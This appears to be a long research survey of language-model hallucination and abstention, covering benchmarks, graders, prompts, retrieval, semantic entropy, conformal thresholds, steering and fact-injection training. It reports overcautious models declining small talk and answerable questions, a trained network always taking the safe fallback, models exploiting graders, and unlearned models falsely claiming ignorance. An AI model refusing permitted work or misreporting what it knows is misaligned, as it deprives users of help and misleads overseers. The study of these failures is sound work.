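A pet owner says that a vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight, however much medicine they know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show that models need to abstain for reasons other than a gap in their knowledge.

Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones. It covers six situations:

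- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question rests on a false premise.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.
- The answer depends on personal opinion.
- The context lacks a necessary detail.
- The user's intention is unclear.

Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems. Asking for the missing detail or pointing out a false premise counted as abstaining. A language model judged the responses, and it was right 88% of the time on a sample that people had also labeled.

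Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, mainly measuring how often each abstained on unanswerable questions. Results ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a medical set. Among Llama models, going from 8 billion to 405 billion weights made almost no difference. Two models tuned for reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. Their written reasoning often contained doubts that did not appear in the final answer. A carefully written system prompt (instructions given to the model before the user's message) increased abstention without much loss of precision, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it addresses the underlying weakness.

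The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But later work has also found large differences between kinds of question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tests models that read images as well as text. On one set, they recognised that a question was unanswerable 86% of the time when the researchers had removed the evidence, but only 38% of the time when they had made it contradictory. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) suggests one reason for such gaps. In five models with 2 to 14 billion weights, the signal that best separated right answers from wrong ones differed from the one that separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones. A remedy that relies on the model's uncertainty about its answer may therefore miss a false premise.

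A newer benchmark, *DeclineCraft* (2026), extends this kind of test to systems that search for documents. It reports both how often a model abstains correctly and how often it attempts the answerable questions. It also separates abstaining ("I don't know when the bridge opened") from denying the premise ("There is no such bridge"). Without search, 32% of responses to its unanswerable questions were denials. Those questions come from pages published after the models were trained, so a denial may itself be a hallucination.

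All these benchmarks give a question the same label for every model, although one model may know what another does not. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) instead examines why a particular model cannot answer. The reason matters for choosing a remedy, since a larger model might fill a gap in knowledge but could not supply the dog's weight.

### False abstention and lost ability

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a remedy that passes several of these tests and still makes a model worse. The researchers identified a pattern of activations associated with abstention on question-answering benchmarks and added it while the models ran. Abstention rose from 0–44% to 88–98% on ambiguous, subjective and time-sensitive questions, which the researchers had not used to find the pattern. But it also rose from 8–14% to 64–90% on small talk. A Llama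 model answered "Hey man, what's up?" by saying that there was no previous conversation or context.

A test with no answerable questions cannot show whether a remedy makes a model decline questions it could answer. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) reports an experiment in which models received 100 questions without any supporting text, and every answer counted as a hallucination. GPT-4o, instructed to abstain when evidence was insufficient, scored 100%, but a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would have scored the same. The paper's other experiment included ten answerable questions, and the same instruction made GPT-4o decline one of them.

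Training can produce the same result. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find its way through a maze, with an easily reached safe square as a fallback. The network earned 1 point for reaching the exit, 0.4 for reaching the safe square, and nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time. Under two standard reinforcement learning methods, it soon went to the safe square every time, so it made no errors but solved no mazes. Arora and colleagues therefore report success and error rates together. Their own method reduced a language model's error rate on a mathematics competition from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points.

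A fix may also worsen answers to questions the developer didn't mean to affect. Yona and colleagues warn that training a model to refuse obscure questions often makes it evasive about well-known facts or less helpful with reasoning and code. They recommend testing those abilities too.

### Removing the prompt, or training further

The 12 models in Moon's study abstained on 20% of questions when the prompt stated a 75% confidence threshold. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate to 91%. The benefit disappears if a developer removes the line, which shows that the prompt produced it and the models' tendency to guess had not changed. A developer can test a filter that blocks doubtful answers the same way, by removing it.

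This test needs some care when applied to outside sources of knowledge. A system that looks up every reference in a catalogue would also fail if someone disconnected the catalogue, just as a repaired car would if someone took out the new part. A fairer test is to change the prompt or the underlying model and check whether the system still uses the catalogue.

A change to the weights can also be temporary, because companies often fine-tune a finished model for their own purposes. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on ordinary question-answering data and found that it became much less likely to admit ignorance. Probes could still predict from its activations whether a question was answerable, even if they had been trained on the model before fine-tuning. After 60 small updates on examples of appropriate abstention,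 most of the lost behavior returned. The fine-tuning had evidently suppressed the behavior without destroying the information behind it. Developers therefore need to repeat their hallucination tests after every round of training, although the repair may take little training.

### Has the supposed cause changed?

A remedy usually comes with an explanation of why it works, and researchers can test that explanation separately. If Moon's models had been following the stated rule, they would have abstained more as the threshold rose. With the "I abstain" line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 points. The models' abstention depended on the wording of the instruction and hardly at all on the number in it.

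Moon also examined what OLMo 3 had learned from being trained to abstain. If it had learned the limits of its own knowledge, it should have chosen when to abstain better than a system based only on which questions other models found hard. It did not, so Moon concludes that OLMo 3 had learned which questions are difficult in general. That can still prevent errors, but it will not help with an easy question that OLMo 3 happens to get wrong.

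Extra training may improve a model regardless of which examples it uses. *Seeing the Options* (2026) reports that a model for a visual task became better at abstaining after an additional training stage with more examples where the right response was to choose nothing. When the researchers gave a copy of the model the same amount of training on ordinary examples, it improved about as much. The special examples added only about half a percentage point on average, and not consistently.

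An answer of "I don't know" is also poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) studies models that developers have tried to make forget certain facts. One method trained the model to say "I don't know", and the resulting model often refused to answer even though it retained much of the relevant knowledge.

### Graders and answer keys

Every measure described here depends on a person or program classifying each answer as right, wrong or an abstention. Moon compared two automatic graders on 240 randomly chosen replies that had also been carefully checked by hand. A language model's labels matched those from the manual check 97% of the time, while labels from a program that looked for matching words and set phrases matched 84% of the time. Switching to the word-matching program reversed the verdict on two of Moon's seven hypotheses.

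Scoring answers by exact wording can also reward a model for answering when it should abstain. *SAGE-QA* (2026) compares models on 10,000 questions about short passages, some of which do not contain the answer. Gemini scored 1.45 percentage points higher than Claude on exact matches. It matched the expected answer on 283 more answerable questions but also answered 138 more of the unanswerable ones. Most of the difference on answerable questions came from substantive answers by Claude that did not match the expected wording.

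Partial credit is another weakness. In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues give the example of a question whose answer is 24.8, where the grader counts "25" as partially correct. Partially correct answers count in the denominator of the hallucination rate but not the numerator, so a model would lower its rate by rounding numbers it knew exactly, although its accuracy would also fall.

A model may also learn to exploit the grader that supplies its reward. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues used one language model as the judge in training and a different one in testing. Answer keys need checking too, because a question about recent events stops being unanswerable once a newer model has learned about them. DeclineCraft tested for this by comparing models with undisclosed training dates to a model whose training had certainly ended before the pages appeared. That model still got about 20%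 of the answers right by guessing or inference, and none of the others did better, so the test found no evidence of a leak.

### Is abstention itself cosmetic?

Abstention can be seen as hiding a fault, as a filter does, because it adds nothing to the model's knowledge. Even with the good method in the 1,000-question example, the model still lacks the right answer to 500 questions, and it now withholds 20 answers it had right. Someone who wants to know what PGGB stands for still doesn't find out. Zong and colleagues accept that their own prompting method improves the choice of answers, not the model's knowledge, and that it does not solve severe gaps in knowledge.

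The usual reply is that ignorance and hallucination are different faults. Zong and colleagues cite the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that people should assert only what they know. Zong and colleagues imagine an injured person asking a friend how long there is to file a claim. Nobody expects a friend whose legal knowledge comes from television to know the answer, but the friend should say "I don't know" and would be wrong to answer "a year" confidently without enough support. Likewise, the chatbot that answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy" hallucinated because it presented a guess as fact, not because it was ignorant of a genomics tool that most people don't know either.

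Evidence suggests that the two faults can occur separately in models. Shi and colleagues' fine-tuned model still distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions internally but had stopped acting on the difference. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models gave solutions to problems even when their activations indicated that none existed. In such cases, the model already has the information it needs to abstain, and a remedy that makes its answer depend on that information changes a cause of the hallucination.

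The reply is weaker when a model is confidently wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors honest mistakes and say that only more knowledge can correct them. The false associations that Hu and colleagues studied are hard to detect from a model's uncertainty, so a model trained to abstain when unsure would still state many of them. Even where the confidence signal is only weak, preventing most errors through abstention means withholding a large share of the correct answers, as in Yona and colleagues' simulation.

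Users lose useful guesses when a model stays silent whenever it is unsure, so Yona and colleagues propose that models express doubt instead. If a model is 60% sure, it could give its answer and say that it might be mistaken. They would not count such an answer as a hallucination even if it turned out to be false, because they define hallucinations as confident errors. Under that definition, however, a model could eliminate hallucinations by adding "I might be mistaken" to everything. They reject uniform hedging because users learn nothing from it about any particular answer. Expressions of doubt therefore need the same controls as abstentions. They should fall on wrong answers more often than doubts added at random, and more often than doubts added whenever the original model's confidence is below a set threshold.

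The objection is correct that abstaining does not give a model the knowledge it lacks. But a guess becomes a hallucination only when the model presents it as fact, and its tendency to do so is a cause that developers can change. Abstention is a systematic remedy for that tendency if it beats both controls and carries over to new settings; otherwise, the model is only answering fewer questions.

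## How far do prompts, retrieval and checks on the output go?

Many companies that build products on a language model cannot retrain it, but they can change the text it receives, the way it picks each token, its activations while it runs, and what happens to an answer before the user sees it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works on such measures and the research behind them. The measures differ most in whether they add information that the model lacks, as a web search does. Asking the same model again adds none, although it can reveal that the model was guessing.

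### Telling the model not to guess

A short instruction in the prompt can greatly reduce hallucination. In September 2026, an online marketplace for AI agents tested 16 models, as described in Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff*. The models had to extract details such as a price or an author from web pages that did not give them but contained decoys, such as an old price labeled "Was $493.00". Without a warning, the models invented 70.7% of the missing details. When instructed to return "null" for anything not on the page and not to guess, they invented 20.2%. With the warning, Gemini 3.8 Flash invented 1 of 36 missing details and Solar Pro 4 invented 19 of 36. Each model was tested only once, and the published scores leave out the pages that did contain the answer, so a program that always returned "null" would have scored perfectly.

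Zong and colleagues use a more elaborate prompt, I-CALM. They ask the model to state its confidence and tell it that a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. They also list five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so it should answer only when 2p − 1 is more than 0.4, or p is above 70%.

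They tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things. Without instructions, the three models answered at least 96% of the questions.

| Model | Selective error, no instructions | Coverage with I-CALM | Selective error with I-CALM | Selective error, confidence threshold at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53.3% | 56% | 35.5% | 32.3% |
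| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 44.4% | 71% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.3% | 45% | 51.5% | 57.1% |

I-CALM easily beats random abstention, scoring between 38 and 49 points on a scale where random abstention scores zero. Its advantage over a threshold on the model's stated confidence is less clear, since the threshold did better on GPT-5 mini and about equally well on Gemini. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM chose its abstentions 28.7% better than the threshold on average, but that figure combines an 8% loss on GPT-5 mini with gains of 16% on Gemini and 78% on Llama.

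Models do not respond to the announced points as the arithmetic suggests they should. In a version without the five principles, the researchers raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100. GPT-5 mini should then have answered only when it was more than 99.4% sure, but its selective error hardly changed, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points had more effect, but the model still gave 68% of the answers it had right, even though no answer could earn more than one point. Moon's models likewise responded to the wording of an instruction and hardly at all to the number in it.

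When Zong and colleagues removed the request for a confidence rating from the I-CALM prompt, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions and chose less well which ones to skip. The share of questions it got wrong when forced to answer everything changed little across all versions of the prompt. I-CALM is therefore a convenient way to pick a point on the risk-coverage curve, but the model goes back to guessing once a developer removes the prompt.

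### Giving the model documents

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system turns the user's question into a search, selects passages from a document collection or the web, and adds them to the prompt. The model then writes an answer using the passages and what it learned in training. This can improve accuracy greatly when the model lacks the facts. Huang cites an experiment on FreshQA, a set of 500 questions, many of which have changing answers or false premises. Adding search results to the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy by 47 percentage points when graders checked every statement in the answer.

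Retrieval can also help when a model has the facts but follows a misleading association. Hu and colleagues' models made almost no errors once the prompt included both scientists' profiles. But the researchers chose those profiles, while a real system has to find the right text and can fail at several points.

Sometimes the search returns nothing relevant. For example, a question about where a film's director was born does not name the director, so a single search on the question may miss the page with the answer. Some systems search in steps, first for the director's name and then for the birthplace. Huang points out that a mistake in the first step can make every later search look for the wrong person, and the answer will still look coherent. Retrieving more passages also helps, but the gains shrink. In the FreshQA experiment, going from one retained passage to five added 9.2 points of accuracy,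 while going from ten to fifteen added 2.0.

A search can also return a passage that is on the right topic but out of date or false. If a user asks who runs an institution, an old page naming a former director closely matches the question. Models readily accept a coherent false account when it is the only one in the prompt, according to work that Huang reviews. Several pages that agree are not much safer if they all copy one article. One system, Astute RAG, labels each passage with its origin so that the model can weigh the sources. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another, with an overall gain of 0.6.

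A model can misread or overlook the right passage even when it is in the prompt. Moving a passage to a different place in a long prompt changes how well models use it. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs*, an article on a February 2026 test with BBC news stories in six languages, says that a model may fail to extract facts from a document in a language it has not learned well. In a subtler example from *HalluHard*, a model cited the real paper that introduced SimpleQA but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper in fact requires questions to have answers that do not change over time.

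Finally, a model may guess when the passages do not contain the answer. Hintsanen gave GPT-4o-mini ten questions with passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, and it answered three of them anyway. When instructed to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, it answered none, so a simple prompt can fix this fault, at least on a small test.

The same wrong answer can come from any of these failures, so a developer has to find out which one occurred. Huang suggests supplying a verified passage directly, replacing it with a plausible false one, and moving it around within an otherwise identical prompt. If the model answers correctly once it has the verified passage, the search was at fault. If it repeats the false passage just as readily, it is following whatever it receives, and improving how it reads passages will not help when the search returns a wrong one.

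### Search in law, medicine and research

Legal research was an early commercial test of retrieval. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford examined tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that combined language models with legal databases. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without such a database. The results showed that access to a good legal database does not by itself prevent false statements about the law. The tests date from 2024, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for current products.

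*HalluHard* reuses 200 of that study's questions in its legal section. In each conversation, the tested model answers an opening question, and another language model writes two follow-up questions. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim. An automatic judge extracts the claims, finds the cited sources, opens the full text where it can and checks whether each source exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, so the rate includes claims that may be true but have the wrong citation. On about 120 claims that two people also checked, its verdicts matched theirs 97% of the time on the reference and 88% of the time on the content. For coding, the judge instead counts whole responses that use nonexistent packages, functions or options.

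| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 with thinking | GPT-5.2 with thinking and web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate, and the reductions in research and medicine were even larger. But it did not lower GPT-5.2's rate in law or Claude's in coding, so a test in one field would have been a poor predictor of results in the others. Both models now have successors, which may well have lower rates.

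On the research questions, search prevented most faulty references but left many claims that the cited source did not support. The share of claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. The share that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude, but only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so they could confirm that a paper existed but not check its details. A catalogue of references like the one described earlier would similarly prevent most invented titles but would not stop a model from misreporting a real paper.

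A system that searches only when the model thinks it needs to may also skip the search on questions where it would help most. *HalluHard* includes a separate set of short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models hallucinated more often about the real ones and abstained more often on the invented ones. The researchers suspect that a model has seen just enough about an obscure real paper for a guess to seem worthwhile. If so, the model is also likely to guess rather than search.

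### Asking the same question again

If a model is guessing, it will often give a different answer the next time. Semantic entropy is a finer measure of this than the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tried. The system draws several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates

H = −∑ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the target of sotorasib. If all ten answers name KRAS G12C in different words, they form one group and H is 0. If six name G12C and four name G12D, H is 0.67. Five different answers given twice each would make it 1.61. The grouping matters because a simple comparison of the wording would treat ten paraphrases of the right answer as ten different answers.

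This is a strong way to decide when to abstain, and in Zhang and colleagues' comparison it beat R-Tuning without any training. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, but the system must generate extra answers.

Its main weakness is that repeated answers measure how much the model's answers vary, not whether the most common one is true. If a model has learned a misconception so well that it gives the wrong answer 98% of the time, all ten answers will contain the same error in about 82% of trials (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82). Drawing a hundred answers would estimate the model's tendencies more precisely but still give no sign that the main answer was false. Hu and colleagues found this problem with errors caused by strong associations, where semantic entropy did barely better than chance.

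Hintsanen shows the same failure with passages that disagree. The study adds a gate that blocks any answer with too little support. It calculates

S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

where A is the agreement among three answers, P is the overlap between answers to the original question and to a rewording of it, and C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate blocks an answer if S is above 0.55. When two passages contradicted each other, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked one and stuck to it. Agreement was at least 0.67, stability at least 0.46 and word overlap at least 0.26. Even an answer with all three at their lowest would have had an S of 0.54 and passed. The gate let through seven of ten such answers for each model.

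An instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient caught all of these cases for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Over all 50 questions, GPT-4o hallucinated on 30% with neither measure, 18% with the gate and none with the instruction. Adding the gate to the instruction changed nothing for GPT-4o. The gate was more useful with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older model that follows instructions less reliably. On the 100 questions without supporting text, that model abstained 62 times with the instruction alone and every time with the gate. These questions were easy to block, because C is zero without text, so an answer passes only if A and P add up to at least 1.35 out of a possible 2.

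A model can also review its own draft. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes questions about the claims in its draft, answers them separately and then revises. Answering separately reduces the influence of the draft's wording, but the answers still rely on what the model learned in training. Huang cites tests on reasoning problems in which models that tried again without outside feedback sometimes kept their errors or added new ones.

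Checking a draft against retrieved documents brings in new information, but the editing can damage the answer. Huang compares two systems that revised the same drafts using the same evidence. On one set of questions, EFEC raised the draft's support from sources by 12.9 points but fully preserved its original meaning in only 16% of cases. RARR raised support by 8.0 points and preserved the meaning in 90%. Judged on support alone, EFEC would have ranked higher, even though it usually changed the draft's meaning.

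### Guarantees and what they assume

Conformal abstention sets a threshold for declining to answer, with a guarantee that the system will give wrong answers to no more than a chosen share of questions, such as 5%. Suppose a developer has 999 questions with known answers and a score, such as semantic entropy, for each of the model's replies. The developer chooses the most permissive threshold at which the system gives no more than 49 wrong answers. A new question from the same source can be treated as one more member of the set. Even if the system gets it wrong, the total is at most 50 errors in 1,000, so the chance of a wrong answer to a new question is at most 5%.

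The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, because a poor score just makes the system abstain more. A model that gets half of its questions wrong could meet the 5% target by withholding nine answers in ten at random, but half of the answers it did give would still be wrong. The guarantee here limits the error rate, not selective error, and Huang advises stating which of the two a method controls. Zong and colleagues describe a rule that uses the model's stated confidence to guarantee a limit on selective error.

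The guarantee also assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix and their order does not matter. This is hard to ensure in a live product, because users bring new subjects and events change the answers. Moon's threshold failed in this way when it was applied to a different collection of trivia. The grading must also be reliable, because errors the grader missed during calibration do not count towards the 49.

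Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee applies only on average. If 90% of questions are easy, with an error rate of 1%, and the other 10% are obscure, with an error rate of 41%, the overall rate is 5%. A user who asks only obscure questions still faces an error rate of 41%.

For longer answers, a related method called conformal factuality splits a draft into separate claims and removes the least reliable ones, using a threshold again set by calibration. If a document gives an event's location but not its date, the system can state the location and omit the date, which keeps more useful content than declining the whole question. However, a system can also meet its target by removing so much that the answer contains little information, so Huang recommends measuring how much information remains as well as how much is correct.

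### Changing how the model picks its words

Some methods adjust token probabilities while the model writes. Context-aware decoding makes two predictions for each token, one with the supplied passage and one without, and favors tokens that the passage has made more likely. Many methods of this type use a score of the form

s(w) = a log p₊(w) − b log p₋(w)

where p₊ is the preferred prediction for a token w, p₋ is the one to contrast it with, and a and b are weights. Suppose a document names an institution's new director, but the model remembers the old one. With the document, the model gives the old name a probability of 0.5 and the new name 0.4. Without it, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.02. With both weights set to 1, the old name scores ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.5 and the new name scores ln(0.4/0.02) = 3.0, so the model writes the new name. Developers also have to exclude tokens that are unlikely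 under both predictions, because a tiny p₋ can give an absurd word a high score.

The same calculation would favor a wrong date if the passage contained one. Huang notes that the method can then make an answer more faithful to its source but less accurate. It helps with models that ignore good documents, but something else must ensure that the documents are good.

DoLa doesn't use retrieved documents. It compares the final layer's prediction with an earlier layer's and favors tokens whose probability has grown between the two. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it raised the share of a LLaMA model's answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. But false answers also became more common, which the combined score doesn't show. The share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, while the share of informative answers rose from 69.0% to 92.4%. An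 evasive reply can count as true but uninformative on this test, so much of the improvement came from the model giving fewer evasive replies.

Activation steering acts earlier, on the numbers that pass between layers. In a common version, researchers subtract a model's average activations on false statements from its average activations on true ones to get a direction, v. As the model runs, the system adds a multiple of v to the activations h, so that h becomes h + αv. Huang describes an experiment that applied this idea to selected attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. It raised a small LLaMA model's share of true and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3%. However, the typical probability the model gave to the actual next token in ordinary web text fell by about 22%, as its average −log p rose from 2.16 to 2.41.

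A change in the model's behavior under steering does not establish that the direction v represents truth. Huang recommends comparing the effect of v with that of equally large changes in random directions, and repeating the test with reworded statements. Steering can also have unrelated side effects, and in one case it made a Llama model decline to answer a casual greeting. These results mostly come from models several generations old, and steering a commercial model requires access to its activations. The evidence for decoding changes and steering as general remedies is therefore weaker than the evidence for retrieval.

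### What outside measures do well

Retrieval can supply information from after a model's training ended, which better training cannot do. For example, a system that looks up a judgment can find that an appeal court overturned it this morning, even if the model's training ended last month. Without retrieval, the model would have to be retrained after every such change or abstain on anything recent. Retrieval also makes errors simpler to correct, because a publisher can replace a faulty document the same day and every later answer can draw on the new version.

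Retrieved documents also leave a record that people can check. A lawyer can read the relevant paragraph of the cited judgment, and a company can keep the passages behind each answer and later work out whether the search or the model was at fault. This helps only if somebody checks. A real citation may even make a misreported claim more convincing, and in the research questions of *HalluHard*, misreporting a real source was by far the more common fault once the models could search.

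Developers can combine several measures, and the best combinations use different sources of information. Semantic entropy and stated confidence both depend on what the same model has learned, so both can miss a well-learned misconception. Hu and colleagues' comparison showed that a checker with documents is less likely to miss it, although a real system would first have to find the right documents. A sensible design would search before answering, tell the model to abstain if the passages do not settle the question, and compare each claim with its source afterwards.

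Retrieval is a systematic remedy for missing or outdated facts because it changes a cause of hallucination, provided that the system searches reliably and the model uses what it finds. Prompts, repeated answers and conformal thresholds can make abstention much better targeted, but they leave the model's tendency to guess in place and have to work again on every question. Decoding changes and steering can alter that tendency while they are in use, though they usually make something else worse. Searching a larger collection of documents does not help when a model is given the right document and still misreports it, as both models in *HalluHard* often did.

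## Can a model be given better knowledge, or a better place to keep it?

If a chatbot invents a meaning for PGGB, its developer could try teaching it the right one. How well that works depends on when in training the fact appears and in how many versions. Facts that help when added early in training can damage the model's other knowledge when added at the end.

### Restating facts

Pretraining on a sentence once changes a model's weights only slightly, and the change mostly makes that same wording more likely. When a user asks about the fact, different words come before the answer. Restating the fact in the training data trains the model on it more times and in more contexts.

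Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, cite an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which paraphrases raised a model's recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%. They tested whether paraphrases are the best kind of text to add, using 36 scientific papers, legal opinions and medical case reports published after the training data for their model, OLMo 2, was collected. They trained one copy of the model on the documents and nine paraphrases of each. They trained a second copy also on the same material rewritten as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a question-and-answer page, and a third only on these new genres. All three copies were trained on the same amount of text about the documents.

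In the set-up closest to real pretraining, the 7-billion-weight model correctly answered 34.3% of multiple-choice questions about stated facts before this training. Its score rose to 37.5% with paraphrases, 40.3% with the mixture and 42.3% with the new genres alone. The difference was larger on questions that required combining facts, where the scores were 41.7%, 49.2% and 50.9% in the same order. The new genres contained the tested phrases less often than the paraphrases did, so seeing the answers more often does not explain the gain. But the copy trained on new genres alone was worse than the other two at completing sentences with the documents' exact phrases. The advantage of the new genres grew with model size, and a model with 1 billion weights gained little from them.

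In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model generate strategies for studying a document, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one. The model then applied each strategy separately, and the resulting texts became training data. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words produced by each method and tested it, without access to documents, on obscure Wikipedia facts (SimpleWikiQA) and details from companies' financial filings (part of FinanceBench).

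| Extra training | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding details |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, told what kind of test to expect | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, but with the right documents in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

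On SimpleWikiQA, studying the documents worked about as well as having them available when answering, although a larger Llama model with the documents in its prompt scored 91%. On the filings, having the documents available worked clearly better than studying them.

The SimpleWikiQA documents make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia. When Lin and colleagues added other articles, up to 16 times as many, the model recalled far fewer of the original facts. They recovered the loss by making each training step 30 times larger and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text. They then generated a trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles. The resulting 8-billion-weight model answered factual questions better than Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. Restating can therefore work on a large scale, but it took a great deal of generated text, roughly 170,000 tokens per article.

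A rewriter that starts from a whole page may also skip the minor details that models most often lack. *AFCS* (2026) proposes extracting the facts first and then assigning rewriting attempts to each fact.

### What happens when new facts arrive in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses much less text than pretraining, and developers long suspected that fine-tuning a model on new facts would teach it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran the best-known test of this idea, using Google's PaLM 2-S.

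They first had to find out what the model already knew. They asked it each question in ten prompts with different worked examples, and took the most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers from each prompt. If none of the 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They grouped the known facts by how often the model's most likely answer was right. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on question sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

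The model learned the known examples quickly and the unknown ones much more slowly. Accuracy on separate questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. As it learned the rest, accuracy fell. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at the peak but prevented most of the later decline. Across all their runs, the following formula fitted the results well:

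accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

If half the training set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4 points. Accuracy actually fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% at the end of 50 passes. The damage was much worse when every training example was unknown. Accuracy on facts the original model had reliably known then fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% at the end. Accuracy on unknown test questions reached only 3.2%, so the model lost a lot of old knowledge without learning more about anything outside the training set.

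Training on facts that the model got right only some of the time gave 43.6% accuracy, against 40.5% for training only on the facts it knew most reliably, apparently because it taught the model to use its less certain knowledge. Changing the answers to "I don't know" for examples the model didn't know also stopped accuracy from falling with long training, though the model then answered only 56–59% of the questions.

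### Interference between similar names

Accuracy also fell on types of fact that were absent from the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues suggested that the model had learned a general habit of giving answers not based on its knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on three open models and found similar damage. However, their later tests point to a different main cause.

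Researchers taught a model the countries of invented places. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena, made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random labels, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both sets completely. After a million facts with realistic names, its accuracy on real places had fallen 39 points from its peak, compared with no more than 4 points with random labels. If the cause were a general habit of guessing or a shortage of storage space, both sets should have done similar harm.

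A simple model of memory explains the difference. Let k be the model's internal representation of a place and u the direction in its output that stands for a country. One training step on a new place x′ with country a changes the score of country y for an old place x by

Δs = η × [u_y · (u_a − ū)] × [k_x′ · k_x]

Here η is the size of the training step and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how similar the two places' representations are. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents both as cities with similar names. A random label has little in common with Milan, so the push is much weaker. When the researchers made 10,000 names progressively more realistic, the loss rose from 2.1 points to 3.8, then 7.2, then 10.3.

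Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage with self-distillation. They trained the model briefly on known facts, froze a copy, and then continued training with a penalty whenever the new model's probabilities moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on old facts fell about 2 points instead of 15, while the model learned almost as many new facts. Developers who do not want to add facts can update only the attention layers. This left accuracy on old facts at 93%, against 78% with ordinary fine-tuning, and the model learned only 1% of the new ones. Both methods also helped on a real set of instructions. They address a cause of hallucination that fine-tuning itself introduces, so they mostly preserve what the model already knew.

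The mix of known and unknown facts in the training data also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained models on invented people's birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities. As they replaced known facts of one type with unknown ones, the damage grew slowly as long as some known facts of that type remained. When none remained, even a few unknown facts did severe damage. The models also paid less attention to the person's name in the question. Adding a small batch of known facts near the end of training restored much of this attention and reduced the errors.

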